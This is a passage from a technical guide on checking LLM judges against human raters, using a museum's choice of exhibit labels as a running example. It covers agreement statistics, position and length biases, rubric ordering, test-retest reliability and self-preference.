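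The museum needs a judge that can choose the label visitors would find clearer, which resembles the task in MT-bench, and check a label against the catalogue record, which resembles the task in JudgeBench. A judge chosen for its results on one benchmark may be weak on the other.

### Agreement is high for explicit rules and low for taste

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked LLMs to help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data, and used LLM judges to decide whether each response complied or refused. Under the instructions, a response that gives useful guidance counts as compliance, and one that declines at any level counts as a refusal.

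Three people labelled 1,000 of the responses, and each pair agreed with a κ of 0.85 to 0.89. GPT-5.5 agreed with their consensus with a κ of 0.857, and Claude Opus 4.7 with a κ of 0.868. This comparison slightly favours the judges because a consensus contains less noise than one person's labels. But the judges' agreement with individual annotators, from 0.80 to 0.92, was also comparable to the annotators' agreement with each other.

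Agreement is much weaker for creative writing. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), one reader and an LLM judge each compared the same 30 pairs of short stories. They agreed on which story followed its instructions better in 63.3% of cases (κ = 0.544), but on which was better written in only 40.0% (κ = 0.078). This version of κ gives partial credit for near misses on a five-level scale.

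With 30 pairs, both percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 80% for following instructions and from 23% to 59% for quality. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, the judge and the reader would agree 33% of the time by chance. That is within the interval for quality, so the study doesn't show that the judge's view of quality was related to the reader's.

It also can't show that the judge was at fault, because no second reader compared the same pairs, and two readers might have agreed just as rarely. In a separate part of the study, three people scored 100 stories from 1 to 5, and their agreement (α) ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. LLM scores for those stories still had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the three people's average scores, so the LLM scores reflected something the readers had in common.

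### A fairer comparison with an average of raters

Averages can make a judge look better than it is if the human comparison uses single raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with LLMs on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three raters scored 54 from each task to check its scores.

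Morabito and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an average correlation of 0.301 with the mean of the three human raters, while pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.298. They concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the mean of three raters is less noisy than one rater's scores, so anyone would correlate better with the mean than with a single rater.

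This can be corrected. If two raters have a correlation of r, a further rater of the same kind should have a correlation with the mean of k raters of about

√k × r / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

For the acronyms, r is 0.226 and k is 3, which gives 0.32.

| Task | Two raters | Expected for a fourth rater against the mean | GPT-5 against the mean | 95% interval for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.73 |
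| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.42 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.41 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than expected of a fourth rater on the images, where there was a target picture to compare with. On the other two tasks, its correlation was about half of what a fourth rater should reach. The intervals are wide enough to include the expected values, so 54 results are too few to establish whether GPT-5 was worse than a person or as good.

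Morabito and colleagues attribute the low correlations on the open-ended tasks to the tasks' subjectivity, not to the judge. They may be partly right, since people find different things funny, but a judge that couldn't recognise a joke would also produce a low correlation. The low correlation for the employer messages may also have arisen because GPT-5 saw the job description and the participants' instructions, while the raters saw only the message.

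The museum can avoid this problem by comparing each rater with the majority of the other four, as in the check for careless raters, and comparing the judge with those same majorities.

### Evidence from current models

The most recent evidence comes from *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a benchmark of difficult software tasks, each with a list of criteria written by an experienced engineer. The paper compares three possible graders (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) with human engineers. On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the first engineer's work, which provides a comparison between humans.

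For individual criteria, such as whether a report mentions a particular risk, the graders agreed with the first engineer on 85–86% of 293 verdicts, and the second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. These figures are probably all too high, because whenever the three models gave the same verdict on a criterion, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it. An engineer who was unsure could accept the models' answer, which would raise agreement between the engineers as well as between engineers and models.

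The engineers also chose the better of two attempts at the same task, for 15 pairs.

| Compared with the first engineer | Same choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 14 of 15 | 68% to almost 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 of 15 | 68% to almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 15 | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |

Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the graders. Even the difference between 14 and 9 matches is not statistically significant. Because both graders judged the same pairs, the right test uses only the pairs where one matched the engineer and the other didn't. Its p-value is between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on how their misses overlap.

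The results show that a current model can come close to an engineer's overall choices. They also suggest that agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee overall agreement, since GPT-6 Astra did as well as the others on individual criteria but not on overall choices. An overall preference depends on how much weight each criterion gets, so two graders can agree on every fact about two labels and still prefer different ones.

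The 293 verdicts also contain less information than 293 independent verdicts would. The reported interval for the second engineer, 78% to 92%, is about as wide as 100 independent verdicts would give, probably because verdicts on the same task are related. None of the three models is the benchmark's actual grader, GPT-6 Sol, which Heiner and colleagues chose after an internal comparison in which they also considered price.

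The museum has the same problem. If its judge agrees with the panel's majority on 21 of the 30 pairs, agreement is 70%, with an interval from 51% to 85%. The lower end is barely above the 50% expected from random choices. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points on either side would take about 320 pairs.

### Single outputs and system averages

A judge can be unreliable on single outputs and still rank systems well, because averaging over many outputs cancels random errors. Suppose the judge's score and the human score for an output each equal the system's true quality plus noise, where the two noises are independent and each has nine times the variance of true quality. The correlation between judge and human scores for single outputs is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging 100 outputs per system cuts the noise variance from 9 to 0.09, which raises the correlation to 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.92.

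Averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias toward particular systems, and this bias limited the correlation in Anand's study. If the variance of the bias is half that of true quality, the correlation can't exceed 1 / √1.5 = 0.82.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows the effect of averaging in real data. In the study, 151 people rated responses from 25 LLMs on five traits, such as how guarded or wordy the responses were. Their ratings of single responses agreed only modestly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 would mean that raters never differed. Contreras then averaged the human ratings for each model, typically 37 per model, and compared these averages with those from three LLM judges. The mean correlation across the five traits was 0.51, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.66.

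Even these human averages were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the human reliability estimates what it would be with unlimited human ratings. The estimates are about 0.95 for wordiness, 0.80 for guardedness and only 0.45 for deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement). They are rough, with only 25 models, but they suggest that the judges and the people understood some traits in much the same way and others differently.

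System-level correlations also depend on which systems are compared. It is easy to rank a very good system above a very bad one, so a wide range of quality produces a high correlation. Xu and colleagues reported a leaderboard whose correlation with human rankings was 0.96. Because of this effect, that figure doesn't mean the judge is right about 96% of outputs, or that it can tell which of two systems ranked next to each other is better.

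The museum has only two systems, so a correlation between system averages would be meaningless. It can compare win rates instead, but these show little about how often the panel and the judge agree on individual objects. If each prefers A on 60% of objects, they could agree on every object or on as few as 20% of them. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 52%.

A judge can agree with the panel on most objects and still give a misleading win rate for one system. Suppose the panel prefers system A's label for 60% of objects, and the judge agrees with the panel on 80%. If the disagreements split evenly between the two systems, the judge's win rate for A is also 60%. If they all favour A, it is 80%. The museum should therefore count how many disagreements go each way, not just the total. It needs high agreement on single pairs if the judge will choose the better label for each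 object, but to choose between the two systems it mainly needs the disagreements to balance out.

### Does a judge agree with itself?

*Test–retest reliability* measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it judges the same items again. Published figures for LLM judges vary widely. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on MT-bench and found an α between 0.89 and 0.99. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reported an α between 0.27 and 0.56 for three open models, each run three times on the same benchmark. The most consistent of the three, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of comparisons.

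Much of the difference probably comes from a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Norman and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always chose the most likely word. Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on in their main runs. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so temperature may not be the only cause.

Less randomness doesn't necessarily make a judge's verdicts better. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with the average sampled run. These differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs, although they conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance. Taking the majority of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points,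 a modest gain for three times the computation.

An LLM judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models gave 97% and 92% of responses the same score all three times, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34. In Norman and colleagues' study, the most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest α of 0.992 on MT-bench but a κ of only 0.289 on JudgeBench, partly because it tended to choose by position.

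The museum can still easily check the judge by repeating its 30 comparisons three times. If many verdicts change, the judge is unreliable on those pairs, or the labels are about equally good. If none change, the museum has ruled out only random variation as the problem.

### What agreement means when people legitimately differ

Some pairs have *rating indeterminacy*, which means that more than one verdict is defensible under the question that raters received. For example, one visitor may reasonably prefer a label that explains how a bowl was made, while another may reasonably prefer one that describes the wedding where people used it.

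Suppose 60% of visitors would choose label A and 40% would choose label B. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random visitor 60% of the time. A judge that chooses A in 60% of runs and B in 40% reproduces the visitors' split exactly, but it agrees with a random visitor only 52% of the time. Scoring against the majority label would give the first judge 100% and the second 60%.

The first judge always agrees more often with single votes, and it is the better choice if the museum will hang one label and wants the more popular one. If the museum instead wants to know how many visitors would be happy with each label, the second judge is better, and the museum should compare the judge's shares with the visitors' shares.

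The panel's vote splits limit how often a judge can match the raters' votes. Suppose the five raters are unanimous on 10 of the 30 pairs, split four to one on 10, and split three to two on 10. Two raters then agree 67% of the time on average. A judge that sided with the majority on every pair would match 80% of the individual votes, the most any judge could match on these pairs. This limit is generous because some majorities will arise by chance. Even if all five raters tossed coins, a judge that sided with every majority would still match about 69% of the votes.

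Splits also help show which disagreements matter. Two judges could each match the majority on 24 of these 30 pairs, or 80%, but miss different kinds of pairs. If the first judge missed six pairs with a three-to-two split, it would still match 76% of the individual votes, because two of the five raters agreed with it on each of those pairs. If the second missed six unanimous pairs, it would match only 60% of the votes, and the museum should read those six pairs before using that judge.

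Some disagreement arises only because raters read the question differently, and a clearer question may reduce it. The museum can check for this by asking raters for their reasons. It can also ask whether they would accept either label, since raters who choose different labels but accept both disagree much less than their votes suggest.

When raters fall into groups with different preferences, a single agreement figure can hide which group the judge agrees with. In the divided panel described earlier, a judge that agreed with the three raters who mostly chose A could match the majority nearly every time, however often it disagreed with the other two. The museum should therefore calculate the judge's agreement with each rater separately.

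## Do order, length and formatting sway LLM judges?

An LLM judge can agree with people on most pairs and still respond to things that have nothing to do with quality, such as which label it reads first. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an output because of where it appears. To measure it, the museum can have the judge compare every pair twice, once with A's label first and once with B's. Suppose the 30 objects give these verdicts:

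| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 13 |
| B | B | 7 |
| A | B | 9 |
| B | A | 1 |

On 20 objects, the judge picks the same label both times. On nine it picks whichever label comes first, and on one it picks whichever comes second. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two outputs swap places, is therefore 10 out of 30, or 33%.

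Evaluators also measure the share of all verdicts that go to the first output, because the flip rate doesn't show whether the changes favour one position. Here that share is 38 out of 60, or 63%. The position bias is its distance from an even split, 0.13. (On this measure, the 8.6-point order effect that Anand found is a bias of 0.043.) A wins 73% of the objects if its label always comes first and 47% if it always comes second, so the museum's choice of order would decide which system looks better.

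### Ties, dropped pairs and models

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging gives A a 60% win rate. When the judge picks the first label both times, A and B get one win each, so a constant bias towards the first position favours neither system. The museum still has to decide what to do with the ten inconsistent pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to accept a verdict if it holds in both orders and record a tie otherwise. If a tie counts as half a win for each system, A gets 13 + 5 = 18 out of 30, or 60%, the same as with averaging.

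Dropping the inconsistent pairs leaves A with 13 wins out of 20, or 65%. This is A's win rate only on the objects where the judge's verdicts were consistent, which isn't what the museum asked.

Counting flips as ties makes the most sense if the judge flips mainly when two outputs are about equally good. Brocai and Becker (2026) found that this is largely the case in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They had six small and mid-sized models compare 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. They used human ratings to measure how far apart the two texts in each pair were. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the furthest quarter.

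The overall flip rate was a weak guide to how well a judge ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of the passage pairs, always towards the first text, but its ranking still correlated with the teachers' at 0.676. GPT-5.4-nano flipped on only 22% and did little better, at 0.691. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but its correlation of 0.56 with overall consistency was not statistically significant.

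Twelve combinations is a small sample, and these judges ranked texts that differed widely. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the systems are nearly equal. The museum's two candidates may be nearly equal, and a judge that reverses its verdict on most close pairs would be little help in deciding which is better.

The third option is to model the order effect. Let g be the judge's preference for A's labels on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, and κ its lean towards the first position. Then

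log-odds that A wins when shown first = g + κ

log-odds that A wins when shown second = g − κ

Half the sum of the two is g, and half the difference is κ. With only one order, the museum would know g + κ but not g or κ separately. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a model that also allows for ties and for differences between human raters. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the model estimated a lean of 0.01 for a judge designed to have no position bias and 1.40 for one designed to have it.

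In the museum's example, win rates of 73% and 47% give log-odds of 1.01 and −0.13. This makes g 0.44, or a 61% win rate for A, close to the 60% that averaging gives. The two methods differ more when the lean is stronger. If A won 95% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second, averaging would give 61%, but the model would give 73%. Under the model, averaging still identifies the right winner but pulls the win rate towards 50%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaged win rates generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, so it estimates each judge's order effect separately.

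Cai and colleagues also work out when a set of comparisons is enough to separate position from preference. With three systems, showing each pair in just one order can be enough. Suppose the judge always sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero on a single scale, so the three log-odds add up to 3κ. But a judge that really did prefer A to B, B to C and C to A could produce the same pattern, and the model would wrongly fit this as position bias. Showing every pair in both orders avoids that problem, and with only two systems it is the only way to separate position from preference.

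### How much position bias do judges have?

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found that position bias on MT-bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Newer models were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and the much older GPT-4o had 0.045. Bias also varied within a model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest of all the judges.

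The highest values may be on a different scale from the one Norman and colleagues describe. Without ties, position bias can be at most half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit when every flip favours the same side. Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of 0.189 in a separate set of runs, so its bias should be about 0.095 at most. The published figure may be the difference between how often the judge chose the first answer and how often it chose the second, which is twice as large, or ties may have affected it. If all the figures are differences of this kind, the ranking of the judges stays the same.

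A judge with low position bias can still be inconsistent. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the order was swapped. Some flips favored the first position and others the second, so they largely cancelled out in the bias score. Some were probably unrelated to order, since this judge was also one of the least repeatable when nothing changed. As with human raters, repeating some pairs in the same order helps to separate the effect of order from random variation.

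Position bias can also change direction from one task to another. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts in Brocai and Becker's study, it chose the first text 97% of the time for reading passages and 3% of the time for student essays. The museum therefore can't correct its own results by subtracting a published figure for a judge's position bias.

### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

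On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B was highly repeatable (test–retest α of 0.979), but it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

These results are compatible because a rerun shows the judge the same pair in the same order, so a judge that always picks the first answer will pick it again every time. Repetition detects random variation, but detecting the effect of order requires swapping the answers. Norman and colleagues advise anyone who finds a test–retest reliability above 0.95 to check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

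Most judges flipped more often on the harder benchmark, with a median flip rate of 0.17 on JudgeBench compared with 0.09 on MT-bench. The two judges that were best at finding the correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-bench, on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs. A judge that can work out the right answer can use it instead of position to choose, but there is no right answer when comparing two accurate museum labels.

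### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

Scoring outputs one at a time avoids any effect from their order, but the rubric still lists the possible scores and criteria in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether that order matters. They gave six open models a five-point scale with a description of each score, and shuffled the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would then choose each position 20% of the time.

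On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the top option in the list 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often. Gemma-3-27B chose the top option 11.5% of the time and the bottom one 31.4%. The larger model was less biased in the GPT-OSS family but more biased in the Gemma family, so size doesn't reliably predict position bias.

The order of the criteria also affected scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The difference between a criterion's highest and lowest average scores across positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and 0.80 at most.

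These shifts can change which output wins. The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores listed in their normal order and once using an average over ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, because a single order gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging separates tied candidates.

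Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, so the line in the museum's prompt that tells the judge not to reward a label for its position may do little. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders helped most. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so a museum that scores labels with a rubric can shuffle the rubric three to five times and average the scores. The improvement came mainly from the strongly biased judges.

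### Two results on length that seem to conflict

Norman and colleagues also measured *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer outputs. For all 21 judges, they found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. They conclude that length matters much less than it did for judges in 2023, at least with the one prompt they used.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, seemed to find the opposite. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two answers with the same content 100% of the time. It also chose an answer formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points and similar marks) over the same answer in plain text 100% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was also one of Norman and colleagues' judges, and its correlation of 0.010 was the highest of the 21.

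Both results can be right because they measure different things. When two answers have equal content, the judge has no other basis for choosing, so even a slight preference for elaboration can decide every verdict. A result of 100% therefore shows that the judge prefers elaboration, but not how strongly. Real answers on MT-bench also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which a slight preference would rarely outweigh. The correlation shows whether length predicts verdicts across a particular set of answers.

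Length is also only a rough proxy for elaboration. GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to answers that contained obvious filler. A judge's scores could rise strongly with extra explanation and fall strongly with padding, yet have almost no correlation with length.

A raw correlation doesn't account for quality either. If the longer answers in a set tend to be worse, an unbiased judge will produce a negative correlation, and a correlation of zero would suggest bias. The best approach is therefore to compare the judge's preference for length with that of people who judged the same pairs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues did this on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs with human verdicts. On its ordinary pairs, the longer answer was better 56% of the time and GPT-4o-mini chose it 55% of the time. In one subset built to mislead judges with superficially attractive answers, the longer answer was better only 13%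 of the time, but the judge chose it 40% of the time. A judge can therefore look unbiased on ordinary pairs because length and quality happen to go together there.

To test whether elaboration could change a ranking, the researchers built sets of 30 short overviews of the Moon. Each overview made six statements, and exactly five overviews in each set had all six correct. About half the overviews also followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no facts. On average, GPT-4o-mini ranked only 56% of the five correct overviews in its top five. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 76%, so elaboration explained some but not all of the errors.

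The stronger judges, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct overviews without any correction, though each judged only one to three sets. Judging every pair in both orders did not help the five weaker judges that favoured elaboration, which found 61% of the best overviews on average with or without it.

### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons alone can't be used to estimate how much a judge likes elaboration. Adding elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model and subtracting its estimated effect therefore requires more than these comparisons.

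Let qᵢ be the quality of output i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the output is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. The judge's taste for elaboration is c, and its lean towards the first position is κ. The log-odds that output a, shown first, beats output b are

q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate output and take δ away from c. The log-odds become

(q_a + δx_a) − (q_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ

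= q_a − q_b + δ(x_a − x_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ

= q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

The last line is the same as the original formula, so both versions predict the same result for every comparison. Suppose an elaborate label beats a plain one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, after judging the pair in both orders to remove the position effect. The elaborate label may be better by 1 and the judge neutral, the labels may be equally good and the judge biased toward the elaborate one by 1, or the elaborate label may be worse by 1 and the bias 2. Collecting more verdicts only makes the 73% estimate more precise. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with real judges and found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c, as expected from the algebra.

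Position doesn't have this problem because the museum can move a label from first to second place without changing its quality. Swapping the order doesn't control for length, though, because each label is the same length in both positions.

A correction based only on comparisons therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues examine the assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated, so that any tendency of elaborate outputs to win counts as bias. The table shows what share of the truly best outputs a judge found with and without such a correction.

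| Material | Is length or elaboration linked to quality? | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon overviews, Llama-3.1-8B | No, by design | 50% | 82% |
| Moon overviews, GPT-4o-mini | No, by design | 56% | 76% |
| SummEval news summaries | Yes, people scored longer summaries higher | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar chatbot answers | Yes, the reference ranking favoured longer answers | 58% | 52% |

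GPT-4 produced the reference ranking for Nectar and may have had its own length bias, so the harm is less certain there than on SummEval.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the true correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which it started to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the number of outputs and the strength of the bias. When the judge was strongly biased, the correction could help even at a fairly high correlation. When the judge was unbiased, the correction lowered the share of best outputs found from 86% to 79%.

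The museum has good reason to expect that more detailed labels will tend to be better. A label that explains what a krater was for is longer than one that only uses the word, and visitors will probably find it clearer. A correction that treated all added detail as bias would penalise the labels the museum wants.

### Trusted labels and paired versions

One remedy is to test the correction on a few comparisons with trusted verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected results agree with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected results. They tried this rule on 60 sets of outputs, drawing the trusted verdicts 100 times for each set. With ten or more trusted verdicts, they never applied a harmful correction. Since there were only 60 separate sets, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 6%.

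The rule was also very cautious. When a correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten trusted verdicts and 59% of the time with 40. Those verdicts came from known answers, whereas a five-person panel's majority will sometimes be wrong on close pairs, so the museum would probably need more verdicts. Human labels can also be used to estimate how large the correction should be.

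The other remedy is to show the judge the same content in two forms. The museum could write a plain and an elaborate version of a label, with identical facts, and have the judge compare them. If both versions have the same quality, q cancels out and the log-odds that the elaborate version wins when shown first are c + κ. Showing the pair in both orders then separates c from κ. In the researchers' tests with four open models, this made it possible to estimate c from the verdicts, and larger sets gave more information about it.

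If the judge picks the elaborate version every time, as GPT-4o-mini did, these pairs show that c is positive but put no upper limit on it. The judge also has to compare elaborate versions of weaker labels with plain versions of better ones, to measure how much quality it will give up for elaboration. The researchers' sets included both kinds of comparison.

This design instead assumes that the two versions are equally good. That was safe for the Moon overviews because the extra clauses added no information. On a museum label, the extra words may help visitors, and c would then include a real improvement. The human panel can check this by voting on some of the same pairs. If the raters also prefer the elaborate version, the museum shouldn't treat all of the judge's preference as bias.

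### Testing a judge with altered inputs

Checks like these take time to prepare by hand. The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues released under an open licence in February 2026, automates much of the work for judges that score one output at a time. The user supplies outputs with their correct scores, along with the judge's model, prompt and rubric. An LLM then writes altered versions of the outputs, and a second LLM can check them. A person can accept, edit or reject each version before the judge scores it. The harness reports how often the judge gives the expected score.

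Some alterations should leave the score unchanged, such as adding blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrasing the text, or making it longer or shorter while keeping the same content. Unaltered copies test whether the judge gives the same text the same score each time. Other alterations, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric, should change the score. The harness can also generate examples for every level of a scale and edit the transcripts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

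The human check matters most for complicated material. In Dev and colleagues' trial, the reviewers accepted the altered essays and short answers unchanged, but had to edit 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation.

The trial used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. They scored student essays from the Persuade set on a scale of 1 to 6 and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content in HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the share of scores that were as expected, averaged across the four judges.

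| Alteration | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges more than changes in wording. The first row makes that doubtful for the Persuade essays. Judges gave the expected score to only 38% of identical copies and did slightly better on two of the three layout changes, so formatting alone can't explain the low scores. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered judges' results by 7 to 18 points compared with identical copies, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered them more than layout did. With only about ten outputs per test, one different verdict moves a judge's result by around 10 points, so most of these differences could be chance.

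The museum can run a similar test on its pairwise judge. It could take 30 pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, add blank lines or bullet points to the losing label, and count how often that label now wins. It should also rerun the original pairs unchanged. If three verdicts change with the new formatting and three change without it, the test provides no evidence that formatting matters.

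## Do LLM judges favour their own outputs?

Suppose system A and the museum's judge run on the same model, and the judge chooses A's label for 70% of the objects. This could be *self-preference*, an extra preference for an output because the judge itself produced it. The judge could also be right that A's labels are better.

How often an LLM judge chooses its own answers can't show bias without an outside verdict on their quality, because a judge can choose its own answers most of the time and still underrate them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time, but three LLMs unrelated to either model gave its answers a win rate of 54.5%. Those three are only a rough guide to quality, since they agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test pairs.

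### Recognition or familiarity?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews two explanations for self-preference, both proposed in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues instead proposed familiarity as the cause, having found that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, so the model could score that writing highly without recognising it.

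The link between self-preference and self-recognition doesn't rule out familiarity as the cause, because a distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more predictable. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour the outputs of other models that write like it does, which self-recognition alone wouldn't explain.

### Deserved and undeserved self-votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start by splitting a judge's votes for itself into deserved and undeserved ones. An answer key, or a group of unrelated LLMs, decides which output is really better. Bias is then the judge's self-vote rate minus the share of comparisons in which its output is better (its accuracy):

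bias = (1 − accuracy) × undeserved rate − accuracy × (1 − deserved rate)

The undeserved rate is how often the judge votes for its own output when that output is worse, and the deserved rate is how often it does so when its output is better.

If the judge's output is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, a deserved rate of 0.9 and an undeserved rate of 0.4 mean that it picks its own output in 54 of those 60 comparisons and in 16 of the other 40. It picks its own output 70 times instead of 60, because it makes 16 undeserved picks and misses 6 deserved ones. The bias is therefore 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

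But a judge can get a high score on this measure by guessing. If it picks at random every time, both rates are 0.5 and the bias is 0.5 minus its accuracy. A weak model that writes the better output only 10% of the time would have a bias of 0.40 without favouring its own outputs.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each prompt on which the judge's output lost to a rival's, they found another model's output that also lost to that rival, and asked the judge to compare it with the rival's. Neither output is the judge's own, so its wrong votes show how often it errs on such prompts anyway. Only the amount by which the judge's undeserved votes for itself exceed these errors counts as self-preference.

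In the museum's case, the judge might choose A's label over B's on 40% of the objects where B's is better. If it also chose system C's label over B's on 35% of the objects where B's is better than C's, the excess for A would be only 5 percentage points.

### Which results survived the control?

The researchers applied this control to data and methods from four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results. The third column is the second column minus the published difference.

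| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse output | Votes for another model's worse output | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY (reading questions) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
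| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU (exam questions) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

After accounting for how often judges choose other models' worse answers, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task still show significant self-preference, while chance alone would produce about three. Gemma-2-9B, for example, voted for its own worse answers about twice as often as for other models' worse answers. Llama-3.1-8B's apparent self-preference on QuALITY disappears under this comparison, because it chose other models' wrong answers even more often than its own.

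Averaged over the 50 combinations other than news summaries, subtracting the control lowers the undeserved rate by 89.6%, the paper's headline figure. This supports the introduction, which attributes 89.6% of the self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that the surviving results contain 89.6% of the self-preference.

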